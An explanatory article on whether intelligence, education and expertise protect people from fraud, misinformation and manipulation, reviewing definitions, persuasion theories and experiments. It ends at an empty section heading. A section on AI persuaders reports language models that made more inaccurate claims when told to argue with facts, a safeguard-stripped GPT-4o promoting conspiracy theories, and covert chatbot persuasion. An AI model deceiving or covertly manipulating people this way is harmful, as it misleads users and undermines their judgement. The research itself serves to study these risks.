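# Whether intelligence and expertise protect people from deception and manipulation

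## What counts as being deceived, and how protection is measured

Susceptibility to deception is the chance that a person gives in to a deceptive attempt that reaches them. Psychologists, criminologists and computer-security researchers study it to find out who falls for fraud, false news and fake credentials, and why. They have long asked whether intelligence, education or expertise lowers that chance. Many people assume that victims are gullible. For *Exposed to Scams*, DeLiema, Fletcher and colleagues (2019) surveyed 1,408 Americans and Canadians who had reported a scam. Of those who had ignored the scammer, 43% agreed that victims are gullible, as did 36% of those who had lost money themselves.

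Many AI systems now read email, browse the web and act on a user's behalf, which gives strangers a reason to trick them. It would be useful to know whether more capable systems are also harder to fool. The evidence about people is older and far more plentiful, but researchers define and measure "fooled" in different ways, so findings that look contradictory are sometimes about different things.

### Deception, manipulation and persuasion

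To deceive someone is to intentionally cause them to hold a false belief. The traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) also requires the deceiver to know or think that the belief is false. Deception has to succeed, so a lie that nobody believes does not count as deception.

A person can also deceive without saying anything false. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend this week. She answers truthfully that he has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks, but she had a date with him the night before. Philosophers call this a palter. Skill at checking facts is little help against it, because what Mary said is true.

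Intention is harder to define. A medium who believes in her own powers misleads her sitters without deceiving them, though they end up as wrong as if she had lied. The philosopher Thomas Carson has a looser definition, in which it is enough that the deceiver does not believe the claim is true. This covers a promoter who neither knows nor cares whether his fund is solvent, and so seems to fit a good deal of fraud.

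Manipulation has no agreed definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts accounts of it into those that treat it as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure, and each account misses clear cases. The trickery account, for instance, leaves out nagging. A workable definition, close to one that the philosopher Joel Rudinow proposed in 1978, is influence that exploits a weakness in how someone decides, whether or not anything false is said. By this definition, a seller who sets a real deadline so that the buyer has no time to ring her brother manipulates her without deceiving her, while a seller who invents a deadline does both.

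Some cases are hard to classify. Graphic pictures of diseased lungs appeal to a smoker's emotions and may give him no new information, yet few people would call them manipulative. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, describes a speaker who argues for something he believes but leaves out a correct, awkward fact because he fears it would mislead his listener. He says nothing false, and the listener may end up with a true belief, but he has still steered her by controlling which facts she considers.

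Resistance to influence is a poor measure of protection from deception, because people can also be influenced by good reasons. A patient who cancels an operation because her doctor shows her a sound trial has been influenced, and she is better off for it. A man whom no argument could move would be safe from every swindler, but he would also keep every false belief he started with. Researchers who measure only how far opinions shift cannot distinguish gullibility from open-mindedness unless they also vary how good the arguments are.

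### Five traits that often go by one name

Suppose a retired cardiologist is thinking of investing in a currency fund. She is clever in several senses, which may not all help her. Intelligence is the ability to reason and learn across many kinds of task. Education is the schooling she completed. Domain expertise is trained knowledge of a particular field, in her case cardiology. Need for cognition is how much she enjoys and seeks out effortful thinking, which is separate from how well she does it. Psychologists measure it by asking people to rate themselves. Analytic thinking is the habit of checking a first intuition by deliberate reasoning.

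*Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making* (Frederick, 2005) introduced the usual measure of analytic thinking, the Cognitive Reflection Test, which consists of three short puzzles. The best known asks how much a ball costs if a bat and the ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Most people immediately think of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents. The arithmetic is easy, and the difficulty is in noticing that the first answer needs checking.

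Frederick gave the test to 3,428 people, most of them students. A third solved none of the puzzles and 17% solved all three. Even at MIT, the highest-scoring site, about half missed at least one. People who got the bat-and-ball puzzle wrong thought it was easier than people who got it right did. They guessed that 92% of people would solve it, while those who had solved it guessed 62%. The people who got it wrong therefore had no feeling of difficulty that might have prompted them to check their answer.

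In Frederick's data, reflection scores correlated at 0.43 with a general intelligence test and at 0.22 with need for cognition, and intelligence and need for cognition correlated at only 0.19. (A correlation of 0.43 means that one score accounts for about 18% of the variation in the other.) These figures suggest that the three traits are related but distinct. However, a later meta-analysis, *Cognitive reflection, cognitive intelligence, and cognitive abilities* (2022), found that intelligence and numerical ability together account for 69% of the variation in reflection scores. It found no evidence of a separate reflection factor, even in versions of the test built on words rather than numbers. Part of the difference between these results probably comes from Frederick's sample, since students at selective universities differ less in ability than the public does, which lowers correlations.

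When people who score high on the Cognitive Reflection Test are harder to fool, the reason may be that they check their intuitions, or that they are more intelligent or better with numbers. Need for cognition and education are weak proxies for ability, so results about them should not be read as results about ability, or the reverse.

### Discrimination ability and response bias

In an invented example, Ruth and Tom each judge 100 true and 100 false headlines, and each gets 140 of the 200 right. Ruth believes 80 of the true headlines and 40 of the false ones, while Tom believes 60 of the true ones and 20 of the false ones. A researcher who showed them only the false headlines would see Ruth believe twice as many as Tom, and would conclude that Tom is much better protected.

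Signal detection theory, a framework that psychologists first built for the study of the senses, pulls apart the two things at work here. Discrimination ability is how well someone separates true from false. Response bias is a general leaning towards calling things true or calling them false. Puebla, Ferrer-Urbina and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation*, give the standard formulas, where H is the share of true items called true and FA (for "false alarms") is the share of false items called true:

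d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −[z(H) + z(FA)] / 2

The function z turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so 0.5 becomes 0, 0.8 becomes 0.84 and 0.4 becomes −0.25. A d′ of zero means guessing, and a higher d′ means better discrimination. The value of c is negative when people lean towards belief and positive when they lean towards doubt.

| | Ruth | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| True headlines called true | 80% | 60% |
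| False headlines called true | 40% | 20% |
| Discrimination ability (d′) | about 1.10 | about 1.10 |
| Response bias (c) | −0.29 | +0.29 |
| Accuracy if half of all headlines are true | 70% | 70% |
| Accuracy if nine in ten are true | 78% | 62% |

Ruth and Tom are equally good at telling true from false, but she tends to believe claims and he tends to doubt them. Which tendency serves better depends on how much of what they see is false. *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) points out that most people meet more true news than false. Under those conditions, Tom's doubt causes more errors than it prevents, though the reverse would be true in an inbox full of fraudulent invoices.

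In real data, too, one measure can change without the other. *Bad News* is a browser game meant to inoculate players against misinformation, and early studies counted it a success because players rated false headlines as less reliable after playing. Seabrooke and colleagues describe a re-analysis of those studies which found that, in all but two cases, the game had made players more doubtful of news in general but no better at telling true from false. *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias* (Sultan, Tump and colleagues, 2022) reports that accuracy fell from 72.7% to 69.6% when people had six seconds per headline. They became worse at telling true headlines from false, but their overall tendency to call headlines true did not change. Traits may also relate to the two measures differently. In *Susceptibility to online misinformation*, a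 meta-analysis of 31 headline studies, analytic thinking was associated with better discrimination, while more education was associated with a greater tendency to call headlines true.

### Exposure and susceptibility

Outside the laboratory, people have to encounter a deception before they can fall for it. The number of victims in a group depends on exposure (how often attempts reach its members) multiplied by susceptibility (how often those attempts succeed).

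An invented example shows how badly a count of victims can mislead. In one year, fraudsters pitch to 40% of a group of active investors, and 10% of those who hear a pitch hand over money. Among people with no investments, 5% hear a pitch and 30% of those hand over money. Investors who hear a pitch are a third as likely to hand over money, but 4% of all the investors become victims, compared with 1.5% of the non-investors. Anyone who looked only at the victims would conclude that knowing about investments makes people gullible.

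Repeated pitches also raise the chance of being deceived at least once. If each pitch were independent, a person who yields to one in ten would have about a 65% chance of yielding at least once in ten.

Surveys show that the chance of being targeted and the chance of succumbing once targeted vary separately. Holtfreter, Reisig and Pratt (2008), in *Low Self-Control, Routine Activities, and Fraud Victimization*, interviewed 922 adults in Florida. Each additional way people bought things remotely, such as by phone or from an infomercial, raised their odds of becoming a target by 61%. Low self-control had no effect on who became a target, but each additional marker of it roughly quadrupled the odds that a target would succumb. Age can push the two factors in opposite directions. In a Bankrate survey described in InvestmentNews' *Older Americans most likely to face financial scam* (2025), 39%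 of Baby Boomers had encountered a scam or fraud in the past year, compared with 34% of Generation X. Among those who had encountered one, 26% of Boomers lost money, compared with 32% of Generation X. Overall, about one in ten of each generation lost money, a total that hides both differences.

Intelligence and expertise tend to bring money and position, which attract fraudsters, so a fair comparison with other people has to hold exposure to fraud constant, or at least measure it. DeLiema and colleagues did this by surveying only people whom a scammer had approached. Of these, 47% never engaged, 30% engaged without losing money and 23% lost money.

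### Famous victims and the missing denominator

George Shultz and Henry Kissinger, both former US secretaries of state, sat on the board of Theranos, the blood-testing company whose founder a jury later convicted of defrauding investors. A single case like this is enough to show that able and experienced people can be deceived.

We can learn almost nothing from famous victims about how often eminent people are deceived. To estimate that, we would need to know how many comparable people met the same deception, including those who walked away. Fifty eminent victims would be a very bad record if a hundred eminent people had been approached, and a very good one if ten thousand had. We would also need the rate among ordinary people who heard the same pitch. Collections of famous victims contain neither figure, and they are skewed by what gets reported. A Nobel laureate who falls for a fraud makes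 the news, but a bus driver who falls for it doesn't, and neither does a laureate who declines. These cases show that intelligence and expertise don't protect people completely, but they are compatible with strong protection, weak protection or none.

Vivid cases also seem to distort people's sense of how common fraud is. For *Confident You Can Detect Fraud* (2026), the FINRA Foundation, the charitable arm of the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, asked people what share of American adults lose money to fraud each year. The average guess was 46%, but the rate in the study was 14%. Under-reporting probably explains some of the gap, but the foundation also points to media coverage that makes fraud easy to recall.

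Surveys of the general population can estimate what share of people are victims, though imperfectly. Government agencies admit that official complaint figures are far too low, so Gallup surveyed a random sample of 5,173 US adults. It found that 6% had been scammed in 2025, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Americans Lost $68 Billion to Scams in 2025*. That is less than half the FINRA Foundation's rate. The FINRA Foundation's *Does One Size Fit All?* (2022) singles out two weaknesses of general surveys: some respondents do not acknowledge what happened to them, and others never encountered a fraudster.

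### Kinds of evidence and their weaknesses

No single method gets round all of these difficulties. Nine kinds of evidence bear on whether ability protects, and each has a characteristic weakness.

- Theories of persuasion, such as William McGuire's, which separates taking a message in from accepting it, can predict that ability helps or that it hurts until someone measures the steps.
- In laboratory experiments on persuasion, biased judgement and lie detection, participants know they are in a study and usually lose little by being wrong.
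- Headline experiments can separate discrimination from bias, but the results depend on which headlines the researchers pick.
- Surveys and long-running studies of fraud victims deal with real losses, but they rely on people who recognise and admit what happened, and they often mix exposure with susceptibility.
- Simulated scams and phishing emails catch people unawares, but a test that counts only responses to fakes gives full marks to someone who ignores every message.
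- Tests of whether experts can recognise AI-generated work usually put people on the alert for fakes, which daily life does not.
- Fabricated papers that pass expert review show experts failing at their real work, but without a comparison group of non-experts they cannot show how much the expertise helped.
- Case histories show step by step how a deception succeeded, and they have no denominator.
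- Researchers can run the same attack on an AI system thousands of times, but newer models differ from older ones in their safety training as well as in their capability, so a simple comparison cannot say which of the two made the difference.

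## Why ability and knowledge might protect people, and why they might not

In the late 1960s the psychologist William McGuire argued that ability pulls in two directions. Before a message can persuade someone, she has to take it in, a step he called reception, and then accept it, which he called yielding. Able people pay closer attention and understand more, so they are better at reception. They are also better at spotting flaws, so they yield less. The chance that a message influences someone is the product of the two steps:

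influence = P(reception) × P(yielding)

Here P(yielding) is the chance that a person who has taken in the message accepts it. Chaiken (1980) noted that much persuasion research had assumed that anything that changes opinions works through one of these steps.

The table gives invented figures for three messages. The chance of yielding is the same for each message, and only the difficulty changes.

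| Ability | Simple message | Ordinary message | Difficult message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.0 × 0.8 = 0.80 | 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 | 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04 |
| Middle | 1.0 × 0.6 = 0.60 | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 |
| High | 1.0 × 0.2 = 0.20 | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 |

The ordinary message influences the middle-ability group most. Between low and middle ability, reception doubles while yielding falls by only a quarter, so influence rises. Between middle and high ability, reception rises by half but yielding falls by two thirds, so influence drops. Greater ability makes people easier to influence whenever it raises reception by a larger factor than it lowers yielding.

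Everyone understands a simple message, such as a fake text about a parcel waiting at the depot, so only their readiness to believe it matters, and the most able people are safest. A forged set of accounts is harder to understand. Its figures can't deceive someone who can't read a balance sheet, although the auditor's letterhead might.

The model can fit almost any result. If able people are harder to persuade, researchers can say that yielding mattered more, and if they are easier to persuade, that reception did. If ability makes no difference, they can say that the two cancelled out. To test the model, researchers have to measure reception separately, for instance by asking people what the message said, and decide in advance which messages are hard. The model then predicts that making a message harder should shift its influence towards abler people, and this prediction could fail. Rhodes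 and Wood's meta-analysis, which the next section covers, looked for this pattern in existing experiments.

### Careful thinkers and convincing falsehoods

A person can remember every word of a message without having thought about whether it is right. Petty and Cacioppo (1986), in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, therefore focus on what people think in response to a message. They define elaboration as the extent to which someone carefully thinks about the arguments, from not at all to scrutinizing every point. When people elaborate a lot, they judge the arguments on their merits, which the model calls the central route. When they elaborate little, they take the peripheral route and rely on cues, such as whether the speaker is attractive or an expert.

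Petty and Cacioppo give the example of a US Treasury secretary who proposes a tax reform. One listener consults tax attorneys and reworks his own taxes under the new rules. Another supports the plan because he finds the secretary credible. Evaluating the plan as the first listener did requires both motivation and ability. Need for cognition supplies motivation, and knowledge of the topic supplies ability. A motivated listener who knows nothing about tax may still have to rely on cues such as the secretary's credibility. Wood, Kallgren and Preisler (1985), in *Access to attitude-relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*, found that people who could recall little about a message's topic relied on its length as a cue, and were persuaded more by long messages than by short ones.

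The model predicts that careful, knowledgeable people will resist a weak argument from an impressive speaker, but that a strong argument will persuade them more than it persuades other people. Experiments on need for cognition have found roughly this, according to Briñol and Petty's *Individual Differences in Attitude Change*.

However, "strong" here means convincing, not necessarily true. Experimenters usually class an argument as strong if people who think about it have mostly favourable thoughts. By that standard, a fabricated drug trial with a large sample and a proper control group is a strong argument. It will impress a reader who checks for those features more than one who doesn't. *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model* found that the experiments had also mixed up an argument's strength with its valence, roughly how attractive its content is. Some careful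 readers may therefore have been responding to more attractive offers, which fraudsters can also make, rather than to better reasons.

Petty and Cacioppo compare the careful thinker to a student who has studied for an exam. Her answers may still be wrong, but they are more likely to be right than those of a student who relies on the rule that "a" is seldom correct. This comparison seems fair as long as what she studied was true, but a good forger supplies false background information along with the claim to be judged.

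The model also predicts that opinions formed by careful thought last longer and stand up better to counterarguments. If so, a thoughtful person who accepts a good forgery may be harder to talk out of that belief than someone who accepted it because they liked the salesman. Thinking more also doesn't necessarily mean thinking objectively. Briñol and Petty mention that mood can bias the thoughts of people high in need for cognition, and that such people preferred brands advertised as "intelligent, technical, and corporate".

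### Reasoning in defence of a group

Petty and Cacioppo assume that people want their attitudes to be correct. Dan Kahan, a legal scholar at Yale, thinks that on politically divisive questions people often have a stronger motive, which is to stay in good standing with their group. *Ideology, motivated reasoning, and cognitive reflection* (Kahan, 2013) argues that an ordinary voter who is wrong about climate change has no effect on the climate, because nothing she does as one voter or shopper is large enough to matter. But if she disagrees with her friends about it, they may decide that she is stupid or can't be trusted. She is therefore better off, personally, if she reasons her way to whatever her group believes. Kahan calls this identity-protective cognition and thinks it is unconscious. It is a kind of motivated reasoning, which means using reasoning to defend a conclusion one already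 wants.

On this account, ability makes the problem worse. Someone who is good with evidence can find faults in an unwelcome study that her friends would miss, work out what her side ought to think about an unfamiliar technical question, and see sooner that a finding threatens the group. Kahan therefore predicts that the best reasoners on opposing sides will disagree the most, whereas they should disagree the least if polarisation came from lazy, intuitive thinking. *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment designed to decide between similar alternatives. A later section covers the tests of this idea.

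Kahan has described politically motivated reasoning as a case of too much rationality. *Kahan and the Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm*, a post on the blog Bet On It, objects that a person who is rational only when it helps her cause still has too little of it. This is partly a dispute about words. Kahan asks whether her reasoning serves her interests, while his critic asks whether her beliefs follow the evidence. The critic's question is the relevant one for the study of deception, and both agree that she ends up with false beliefs. A more serious objection is that group loyalty may not be needed to explain the pattern. Anyone with good reason to doubt a result will look harder for mistakes in it, and skilled people will find more of them.

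Kahan's argument also depends on errors doing little harm to the person who makes them. An investor who believes in a bogus fund loses her own savings, so the theory gives no reason to expect that ability will hurt her. It fits better when a swindler recruits from his own church and his victims would lose their friends if they doubted him. It may also fit scientists. Kahan (2015) asks whether they differ from the public, given decades of research on how theoretical commitments and institutional ties shape their interpretation of anomalous data.

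### Having reasoning power and using it

The psychologist Keith Stanovich thinks the usual problem with intelligence is that people don't use it. One of his examples is a puzzle. Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? Many people answer that it is impossible to tell, because they don't know whether Anne is married. But the answer is yes, because if Anne is married, she is looking at unmarried George, and if she isn't, married Jack is looking at her.

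Most people can work through both possibilities when told to, or when "cannot be determined" isn't an option. According to Scientific American's *Rational and Irrational Thought*, most people don't do this unprompted, and the tendency to do so is only weakly correlated with intelligence. Stanovich describes people as cognitive misers, who avoid mental effort when a quick answer is available, as it is in the bat-and-ball puzzle.

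Intelligent people can also lack the specific knowledge a problem requires. Stanovich and West (2014), in *What intelligence tests miss*, describe a virus that infects one person in 1,000, and a test that catches every case but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. People most often say that a randomly chosen person who tests positive has a 95% chance of having the virus. The right answer is about 2%, because among 1,000 people there will be one true positive and about 50 false ones. Intelligence makes this kind of reasoning easier to learn, but a person who never learned it will probably get the answer wrong, and a salesman could mislead them with accurate figures about a test.

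Stanovich and West put the correlation between intelligence and performance on a range of probabilistic and scientific reasoning tasks at 0.20 to 0.35, so intelligence accounts for about 4% to 12% of the variation. For several well-known biases, including anchoring (being swayed by an arbitrary starting figure), they report that intelligence made little difference when each participant saw only one version of a problem. People outside the laboratory also see only one version. A buyer shown an inflated "original price" does not see the same offer without it. The Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Sense* describes the most intelligent volunteers as just as miserly and irrational as the rest. That is too strong for the tasks with correlations of 0.20 to 0.35, where intelligence gave a modest advantage.

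Stanovich and Kahan disagree about how intelligence affects bias in favour of one's own side. *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence* (Stanovich, 2013) reports that the tendency to criticise unwelcome experimental results more harshly than welcome ones did not vary with verbal ability. Stanovich would expect clever partisans to be about as biased as other partisans, whereas Kahan would expect them to be more biased. Neither gives any reason to think that intelligence reduces this bias.

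If Stanovich is right, ability should help most when something prompts people to use it. Clever people might do very well on a test when they know some of the items are fake, but little better than anyone else with their own everyday email. A deceiver who understood this would try above all not to seem unusual.

Experts may also grow overconfident outside their own field. A retired cardiologist considering a currency fund may know no more about currencies than her neighbour does, in which case her training gives her no direct protection. She is more vulnerable than he is only if her confidence in medicine carries over to investing, so that she trusts her own reading of the prospectus while he asks his bank. This is plausible, since Stanovich and West list overconfidence among the errors that intelligence does not reliably prevent. But long training could also teach her how much there is to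 know in any field, and lead her to consult an adviser sooner. To settle the matter, researchers would have to compare experts with non-experts who know equally little about the subject.

### The case that people are already vigilant

All of these theories assume that people are fairly easy to mislead. The cognitive scientists Dan Sperber and Hugo Mercier disagree. In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue that humans have mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation from other people. They reason that listening must benefit listeners on average, or they would have evolved to stop doing it. Humans rely on each other's word far more than other animals do, so they must be reasonably good at judging whom and what to believe.

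Sperber and colleagues compare this to walking through a crowd. Pedestrians trust one another not to collide, but they also keep track of where everyone is going, mostly without noticing, and become more alert when somebody behaves oddly. Similarly, a listener may work out what a speaker means while judging how far to trust her.

In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Mercier argues that humans started out distrustful and became more open as they got better at checking what others told them. He rejects the idea that listeners started out gullible and have been in an arms race with liars. Chimpanzees generally ignore a human who points to where something is, because they have little reason to trust others. He thinks people today more often reject true information than accept false information, and points out that those who believe a conspiracy theory have usually heard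 the correct account too and rejected it. The Social Science Research Council, summarising his book *Not Born Yesterday*, says that virtually all attempts at mass persuasion "fail miserably".

If this is right, people have a good deal of protection by default, and intelligence or schooling may add little to it. Differences in how easily people are deceived or manipulated might then depend more on whom they trust and what they already believe.

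One reply is that the mind believes first and checks afterwards. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues showed people statements about supposed Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. People who were distracted during the signal tended to remember false statements as true. Sperber and colleagues answer that nobody had any reason to care what a Monishna was. When other researchers used statements whose falsehood would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", the effect disappeared. The philosophical paper *Belief* nevertheless defends a version of Gilbert's view, on which believing is automatic and rejecting takes effort. It cites evidence that people who take in a claim while distracted go on to reason from it. Both sides agree that people can reject falsehoods when they have attention to spare. They disagree about what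 happens when people don't, which is the state a scammer posing as a bank tries to create by rushing them on the phone.

Critics also object that vigilance evolved among people who knew each other and would meet again, whereas a modern fraudster is a stranger who can vanish. Mercier accepts that the environment has changed, but thinks the change mainly makes people too suspicious. Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* agrees with Mercier that it is sensible to let a small discount or a pleasant advert decide between two nearly identical toothpastes, but adds that manipulators can exploit a habit of responding to such cues.

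The evolutionary argument is also about averages, and fraud can succeed by fooling only a few people. Suppose a swindler emails a million people and one in 10,000 sends money. The email fails as mass persuasion, but it leaves 100 victims, and Mercier's theory does not predict whether they will be less intelligent than the 999,900 who kept their money.

### Opponents who adapt

Sperber and colleagues observe that other people are generally mistaken no more often than we are. The greater danger in relying on them is that their interests differ from ours. Much expert training, however, deals with honest error and natural variation rather than deception. A cardiologist can rely on what she learned about which heart tracings indicate which diseases because nobody is altering the tracings to mislead her. An expert who checks for forgeries has less protection, because a forger can learn which signs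 the expert looks for and fake them.

In an invented example, an inspector checks a warehouse of 100 crates by opening the 20 nearest the door. If ten crates scattered at random hold the wrong goods by accident, she has about a 90% chance of finding at least one. A thief who knows her routine puts his ten bad crates at the back, and her chance falls to zero, though she is as careful and well trained as before. Opening 20 crates at random would bring it back to about 90%. She would never have learned to do this from years of honest mistakes, because any 20 crates work equally well against accidents.

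People also get worse feedback on detecting deception than doctors get on diagnosing disease. A doctor who misses a disease often finds out when the patient comes back, but someone who accepts a good forgery may never find out and may count it as another correct judgement. Their confidence then grows with experience whether or not their skill improves.

Still, expert knowledge should make a forger's job harder. He has to know some cardiology to fool the cardiologist with a fake tracing. Her knowledge protects her best when the signs she relies on are difficult to fake. Mercier gives the example of gazelles, some of which leap on the spot when wild dogs approach, showing that they are fit enough to outrun the dogs. A sick or injured gazelle can't make the leap, so the dogs can rely on the leap as a sign of fitness even though the gazelle would gain by deceiving them.

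## Laboratory experiments on persuasion, biased judgement and lie detection

Few researchers have tested whether intelligent people are harder to influence by measuring people's intelligence, giving them all the same message and seeing who changes their mind. *Self-Esteem and Intelligence Affect Influenceability* (Rhodes and Wood, 1992) pooled the existing experiments, but its estimate for adults rested on five studies. The less intelligent adults changed their opinions more (standardised difference d = −0.58, 95% confidence interval −0.79 to −0.37). If we picked one person at random from each group, the less intelligent one would show the larger change of opinion about two times in three. Among children, intelligence made no difference.

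McGuire's model allows for people with a moderate amount of a trait to be the easiest to influence. Rhodes and Wood found this pattern for self-esteem but had too few data to look for it in intelligence.

Five studies, all more than thirty years old, provide limited evidence. They also measured only how much people changed their minds, so the intelligent participants may have been more stubborn rather than better judges.

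Newer experiments mostly cover related questions. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2010), in *Individual Differences in False Memory from Misinformation*, showed 436 Chinese students pictures of an event and then gave them a written account with some details changed. Students with higher intelligence scores falsely remembered fewer of the changed details. Dolan (2025), in *People with lower cognitive ability more likely to fall for pseudo-profound bullshit*, describes a meta-analysis linking lower cognitive ability to a liking for sentences that sound deep but mean essentially nothing.

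Intelligent people also seem to make better use of corrections. A correction usually weakens the effect of misinformation without removing it (Hutmacher, 2024). In *High fluid intelligence boosts ability to accept corrected misinformation*, Dolan (2024) reports that people with higher fluid intelligence, a general ability to reason, changed their attitudes more after reading a correction. Stubbornness cannot explain this greater change.

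### Careful readers and the quality of arguments

Experimenters can also separate judgement from stubbornness by varying the strength of the arguments. Cacioppo, Petty and Morris (1983), in *Effects of Need for Cognition on Message Evaluation, Recall, and Persuasion*, had students read either strong or weak arguments for a change in university policy. Students who enjoyed thinking distinguished more sharply between strong and weak arguments and remembered more of what they had read. In the second experiment, argument quality also had more effect on whether they agreed with the proposal than it did for other students. Carpenter (2015) pooled the wider literature in *A Meta-Analysis of the ELM's Argument Quality × Processing Type Predictions* and found that, on average, argument quality matters more to people who are processing a message carefully.

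This is better evidence of protection than simple resistance would be. But the experimenters often invented the impressive evidence in their strong arguments, so the results also support the worry that a good forgery persuades careful thinkers more easily than less careful ones.

Schooling can likewise change which message works. During the Second World War, Hovland, Lumsdaine and Sheffield played American soldiers one of two radio talks arguing that the war with Japan would be long. The talk that gave only one side worked better on men who had not finished high school, while the talk that also mentioned opposing points worked better on those who had (*Experiments on Mass Communication*, 1949). A propagandist who knew this could have reached both groups by matching the talk to the audience's schooling.

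### When the persuader is an AI system

Researchers can now use AI systems to hold thousands of separate persuasive conversations under controlled instructions. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 language models argue with 76,977 British adults about politics. The most persuasive of the eight strategies tested was to supply facts and evidence, which moved opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 when the model was simply told to be as persuasive as it could. The fact-heavy instructions also reduced accuracy. One version of GPT-4o got 62% of its claims right under those instructions and 78% under the others.

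A stream of facts should appeal to educated and thoughtful people, so it matters whether they resisted it. The experiment provides indirect evidence on this. In some conditions, the researchers trained models on details about participants, including their education and political knowledge, so that the models could tailor arguments to them. No tailoring method increased persuasion by more than one point. If educated people needed very different arguments, tailoring should probably have helped more, unless the models were bad at it.

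A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), measured knowledge more directly. Members of the British public chatted with either an AI system or a human persuader, without being told which. The human persuaders included champion debaters who had spent about eight paid hours preparing, but the AI systems still moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters. The AI systems' lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among people who knew more. Of the 14 characteristics tested, only people's knowledge of the issue and their initial attitude reliably changed the size of the lead. These figures compare AI with human persuaders, so they do not measure how far knowledgeable people moved in total.

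Participants in general were bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with participants feeling that they had learned a lot.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest result on a thinking trait, need for cognition. Participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser who argued for an assigned answer, right or wrong. Across the first three experiments, the adviser's success rate was 3.9 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in need for cognition. This effect is small compared with the AI adviser's 79% success rate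 on the last question in the first experiment. It also combines responses to true and false advice, so it may reflect a greater tendency to resist any advice more than a better ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

Being right and confident helped more. Jones and colleagues estimated that the adviser would persuade 82% of people who were 50% confident in a correct answer, and still persuade 60% of those who were 90% confident. Among people who started with a wrong answer, the same rise in confidence lowered the figure only from 83% to 77%.

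Their third experiment comes closest to a confidence trick. The adviser was either always right or always wrong for four rounds, then argued against a correct answer that the participant was confident in. The table shows the share of participants whom the adviser talked out of their correct answer.

| Adviser's record in the first four rounds | Participants learned the right answer after each round | Participants got no feedback |
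|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

Feedback protected people from an adviser with a bad record but made them more vulnerable to one that had been honest until the last round. Checking someone's record is sensible, but a deceiver can exploit the habit by first building a good record.

Truth seems to give a persuader little advantage when people have no firm view. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed raised belief in the theory by 13.6 points when told to argue for it, and lowered belief by 12.1 points when told to argue against it. Participants rated the arguments for the conspiracy as stronger. A second conversation that corrected the false claims brought belief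 below its starting level.

All of these participants had agreed to have a conversation, which may make AI persuasion look more powerful than it is elsewhere. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a single openly persuasive conversation moved views by 0.36 standard deviations, while covert persuasion during ordinary chatbot use changed them very little over two months.

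If Stanovich is right that people often don't use the reasoning ability they have, a simple prompt to be careful should help. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), a general warning gave some protection to participants who read it before an AI system tried to change their views. But Wood and Quinn (2003), in *Forewarned and forearmed*, describe how people who expect a very persuasive appeal may start agreeing with it in advance, because that hurts their self-esteem less than being won over later.

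### Biases that ability does and does not reduce

A deceiver can also exploit ordinary errors of judgement. In *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability* (2008), Stanovich and West tested American students on many of these errors and compared the results with their scores on the SAT, a college entrance exam. Higher scorers were no less prone to anchoring or to the sunk-cost effect, the tendency to persist with something because of what one has already spent on it. They were also just as swayed by framing, such as describing an operation by its survival rate rather than its death rate.

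Ability did help with some other errors, such as belief bias (accepting a faulty argument because its conclusion is true) and denominator neglect. An example of denominator neglect is preferring 8 chances in 100 to 1 chance in 10 because eight winning tickets seem better than one.

Stanovich and West propose that intelligence helps once a person notices a conflict between intuition and a rule they know. The ticket problem shows people both sets of odds, whereas someone who hears only the survival rate has nothing to compare it with. The narrow range of ability among students may also have hidden modest effects.

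West, Meserve and Stanovich (2012), in *Cognitive Sophistication Does Not Attenuate the Bias Blind Spot*, described several biases to participants and asked how prone they and other people were to each. Participants generally thought other people were more biased than they were, a gap known as the bias blind spot. It matters because people might compensate for their biases if they knew they had them. The gap was no smaller among participants with higher cognitive ability and if anything was slightly larger. People without a blind spot did no better at avoiding the biases themselves, which the researchers checked because clever people might have been correct to rate themselves as less biased.

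The evidence that the blind spot grows with intelligence is weaker than the evidence that it does not shrink. Scopelliti, Morewedge and colleagues (2015), in *Bias Blind Spot: Structure, Measurement, and Consequences*, built a scale for the blind spot and found that it measured something distinct from intelligence. People with a large blind spot were also more likely to ignore advice. That would matter in a fraud, where a sceptical friend may be the last person able to stop the payment.

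### Experts judging in their own field

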